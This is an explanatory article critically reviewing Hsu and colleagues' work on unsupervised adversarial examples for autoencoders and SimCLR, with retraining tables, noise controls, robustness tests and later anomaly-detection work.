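While the condition holds, the penalty is zero and the search only makes the images less alike. When the loss rises too far, the penalty's weight $c$ grows, which steers the search back toward images that meet the condition. On an MNIST autoencoder, this search succeeded for 99.9% of images in 40 steps. With the same number of steps, a fixed-weight search succeeded for 93.5% when it tried four weights for ten steps each, and for 9% when it tried two weights for 20 steps each.

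Hsu and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. It concerns a quantity $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how far $\delta$ and $c$ would still move in one more step and is zero when neither would move. After $T$ steps, the search has reached a point where

$$\|\mathcal{L}\|^2 \le \frac{C}{\sqrt{T}}$$

for some constant $C$. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. The theorem promises that the search nearly comes to rest, but not that it finds the least similar image, or even one that meets the condition.

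The theorem also rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that gradients are smooth, but the gradient of the penalty jumps at the exact point where the condition starts to fail. The search begins at that point when there is no safety margin, and probably spends much of its time near it. The second is that the mutual information estimate for a given pair of images changes very little from one step to the next. Hsu and colleagues base this on the proof that *MINE* converges to the right value, but that proof applies as the number of samples grows, and here the estimate uses a fixed set of 96 feature maps.

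### How much of the gain comes from extra training?

Hsu and colleagues made one adversarial example for every training image, or copied the image when the search failed. They retrained each model from scratch on the doubled dataset and tested it on ordinary images. As a control, they did the same with random noise in place of the adversarial examples. The table shows the change in reconstruction error on the test images, calculated from the errors they report. Negative numbers are improvements.

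| Dataset and autoencoder | Adversarial examples | Noise, 0.01 | Noise, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sparse | −56.7% | −50.1% | −50.1% |
| MNIST, dense | −11.6% | −5.4% | −7.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −12.9% | +2.4% | +3.4% |
| MNIST, adversarial | −4.3% | +21.1% | +15.9% |
| SVHN, sparse | −73.5% | −66.1% | −67.0% |
| SVHN, dense | −36.1% | +30.2% | +30.5% |
| SVHN, convolutional | −25.8% | −23.4% | −18.8% |
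| SVHN, adversarial | −25.4% | −6.9% | −24.9% |

(An adversarial autoencoder is a type of model in which a second network shapes the latent codes. The name has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

Training on adversarial examples gave the lowest error in all eight cases, but they account for little of the largest reduction, 73.5% for the sparse autoencoder on SVHN. The control used noise of 0.001 instead, which is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image. It was in effect trained on two copies of the same data, and its error still fell by 67%.

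The original sparse autoencoder seems to have stopped training too early. It trained for 50 passes through the data, while the retrained ones trained for 80 passes through twice as many images, about 3.2 times as much training. Error on the training images also fell from 0.00729 to 0.00221 after retraining with the adversarial examples, which accounts for almost four-fifths of the improvement on test images. If the examples had mainly helped the model generalise, the gap between training and test error would have shrunk while the training error stayed about the same.

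The comparison with noise is more informative for the other autoencoders, but random variation makes it less certain. Hsu and colleagues repeated the noise runs and report their spread, but give only one figure for the adversarial examples in each case. That figure is well outside the spread for the sparse and convolutional autoencoders on MNIST. It is about two standard deviations better than noise for the dense autoencoder on SVHN and the adversarial autoencoder on MNIST. In the other four cases, including the sparse autoencoder on SVHN, it is within one standard deviation of at least one noise setting, so those differences could be due to chance.

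The advantage over noise almost disappeared on harder images. With a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples reduced the error by 16.0% and noise by 15.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the reductions were 2.1% and 1.6%. (The paper prints 21.45% for the first of these, but its own error figures, 0.00979 and 0.00958, give 2.1%.)

Hsu and colleagues also added their adversarial examples to SVHN data that already included flipped and rotated images, and the autoencoder's error fell by 62%, from 0.00285 to 0.00107. However, flipping and rotating had more than doubled the error, which was 0.00128 without any augmentation. Adding only the adversarial examples gave an error of 0.00095, which was lower than the combination's.

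Most of the largest improvements come from longer training on more data. The way the examples are built seems to help a few small models in itself. Building them takes far more computation than generating noise, at 1.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or about a day for the 50,000 training images.

### Feature selection

Hsu and colleagues then tried the concrete autoencoder, which picks a small set of input features, such as 50 pixels, from which it can rebuild the rest. To measure how informative the chosen features were, they trained a classifier on them with labels. On five of six datasets, the reconstruction error fell by 2% to 11% and the classifier's accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points. The largest rise, on a dataset of mouse protein levels with only 216 test samples, amounts to three more correct answers.

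On the sixth dataset, Coil-20, which contains pictures of 20 objects from many angles, the reconstruction error doubled from 0.0069 to 0.0137, and accuracy fell from 99.0% to 96.9%. The search had succeeded for only 9% of the images, so more than 90% of the added data were exact copies, which alone shouldn't make the model this much worse. The error on the training images also doubled, and careful tuning didn't reduce it. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the feature selection method and the model's limited capacity. Either the few altered images were very harmful or the training was unstable, and a control trained only on copies would have shown which.

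### Contrastive learning and the comparison with CLAE

For SimCLR, an altered image counts as an adversarial example if its contrastive loss is no higher than the original's. Retraining on such images raised the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 from 91.3% to 92.9%.

Hsu and colleagues compare this with CLAE, an earlier method from *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples* (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2020). CLAE uses the batch attack described earlier, which raises the contrastive loss, to improve embeddings rather than robustness. Like ACL, it keeps separate normalisation statistics for clean and altered images.

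Hsu and colleagues say their gain is 30 times CLAE's gain of 0.05 points. The two gains were measured from very different baselines, as the table shows, and with different training set-ups. CIFAR-10 was also the dataset on which CLAE helped SimCLR least.

| Method | Dataset | SimCLR alone | With adversarial examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 91.30% | 92.88% | 1.58 |
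| CLAE | CIFAR-10 | 83.27% | 83.32% | 0.05 |
| CLAE | CIFAR-100 | 53.79% | 55.52% | 1.73 |
| CLAE | Tiny-ImageNet | 40.11% | 41.62% | 1.51 |

Hsu and colleagues add that CLAE lowered accuracy in their own implementation. This drop is more relevant than the factor of 30, but they don't report its size.

On the other two datasets, CLAE's gains are about as large as the one Hsu and colleagues report, even though CLAE raises the loss whereas their method keeps it low. A contrastive encoder can therefore improve without the reversed definition. PGD, a stronger attack, gave CLAE slightly worse embeddings than a single FGSM step. Neither study trained SimCLR on random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations, so more varied data may explain part of both gains. Ho and Vasconcelos showed that random noise raises the contrastive loss less than their attack does, but a higher loss doesn't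 guarantee a better training example.

CLAE's embeddings also transferred slightly better than SimCLR's to new tasks. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, CLAE scored higher on seven of eight other datasets, mostly by about one point, and tied on the eighth.

### Did the retrained models become more robust?

Hsu and colleagues report three tests of robustness, all with 100-step PGD:

- A SimCLR model retrained with their examples resisted more than 40% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), far more than the original did.
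- An MNIST classifier was fooled less often at every budget when its training data included examples made with an autoencoder.
- Adding the examples to adversarial training helped too. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, PGD succeeded about 8 points less often. On MNIST at 0.4, the model resisted more than 60% of attacks, while adversarial training alone resisted none.

These results are weaker than they look, because Hsu and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack, and PGD alone can miss gradient masking. In the SimCLR test, each PGD step was 0.01, as large as the whole budget, so the attack was crude. RoCL, which trains for robustness directly, kept 40% accuracy under PGD at three times that budget. The MNIST result at 0.4 is also hard to interpret, since Tramèr and colleagues showed that changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The second and third tests involved classifiers, so they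 needed labels.

### Later work up to 2026

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the retraining results. IBM's *UAE* repository, which holds the code, has been read-only since July 2024.

The closest later relative is a method for anomaly detection. An autoencoder trained only on normal data should rebuild normal inputs well and unusual ones badly, so a high reconstruction error signals an anomaly. In practice, autoencoders often rebuild anomalies well too. Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies*, train a second network $G$ to find such cases. It adds noise $\Delta = G(x)$ to a normal input and minimises

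$$\|\Phi(x+\Delta) - (x+\Delta)\|^2 - \lambda\|\Delta\|^2$$

Like Hsu and colleagues, they look for a large change to the input that leaves the loss low. But they compare the output with the altered input rather than the original, so the autoencoder fails when it reproduces an input it should have rejected. They then train the autoencoder to turn the altered input back into the normal one, alternating between training the two networks.

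They also compared learned noise with random noise, at standard deviations from 0.1 to 1. The table gives the AUC for telling anomalies from normal inputs.

| Dataset | Normal data only | Best random noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (one class is normal) | 60.1% | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| Ped2 (video) | 92.5% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Avenue (video) | 81.5% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| ShanghaiTech (video) | 71.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% |

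Learned noise improved performance more than twice as much as random noise on four datasets, which is stronger evidence that searching for noise helps than most of Hsu and colleagues' results. On a fifth dataset, of network traffic, random noise did almost as well. The video figures are the best of five runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

Ordinary adversarial training can also help with detecting anomalies. *ARAE* (2020) argues that autoencoders rebuild anomalies because they rely on low-level features that can describe any image, and that training against attacks discourages the use of these features. An autoencoder trained this way on images of the digit 8 did not rebuild a 1 perfectly, whereas a comparison model did.

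*SeA* (Qian et al., 2024) applies the idea after unsupervised training has finished. It leaves the encoder frozen and makes adversarial changes to its embeddings while training a classifier on them. Accuracy rose by 2% on average over 11 tasks, but the encoder didn't improve, and the classifier needed labels.
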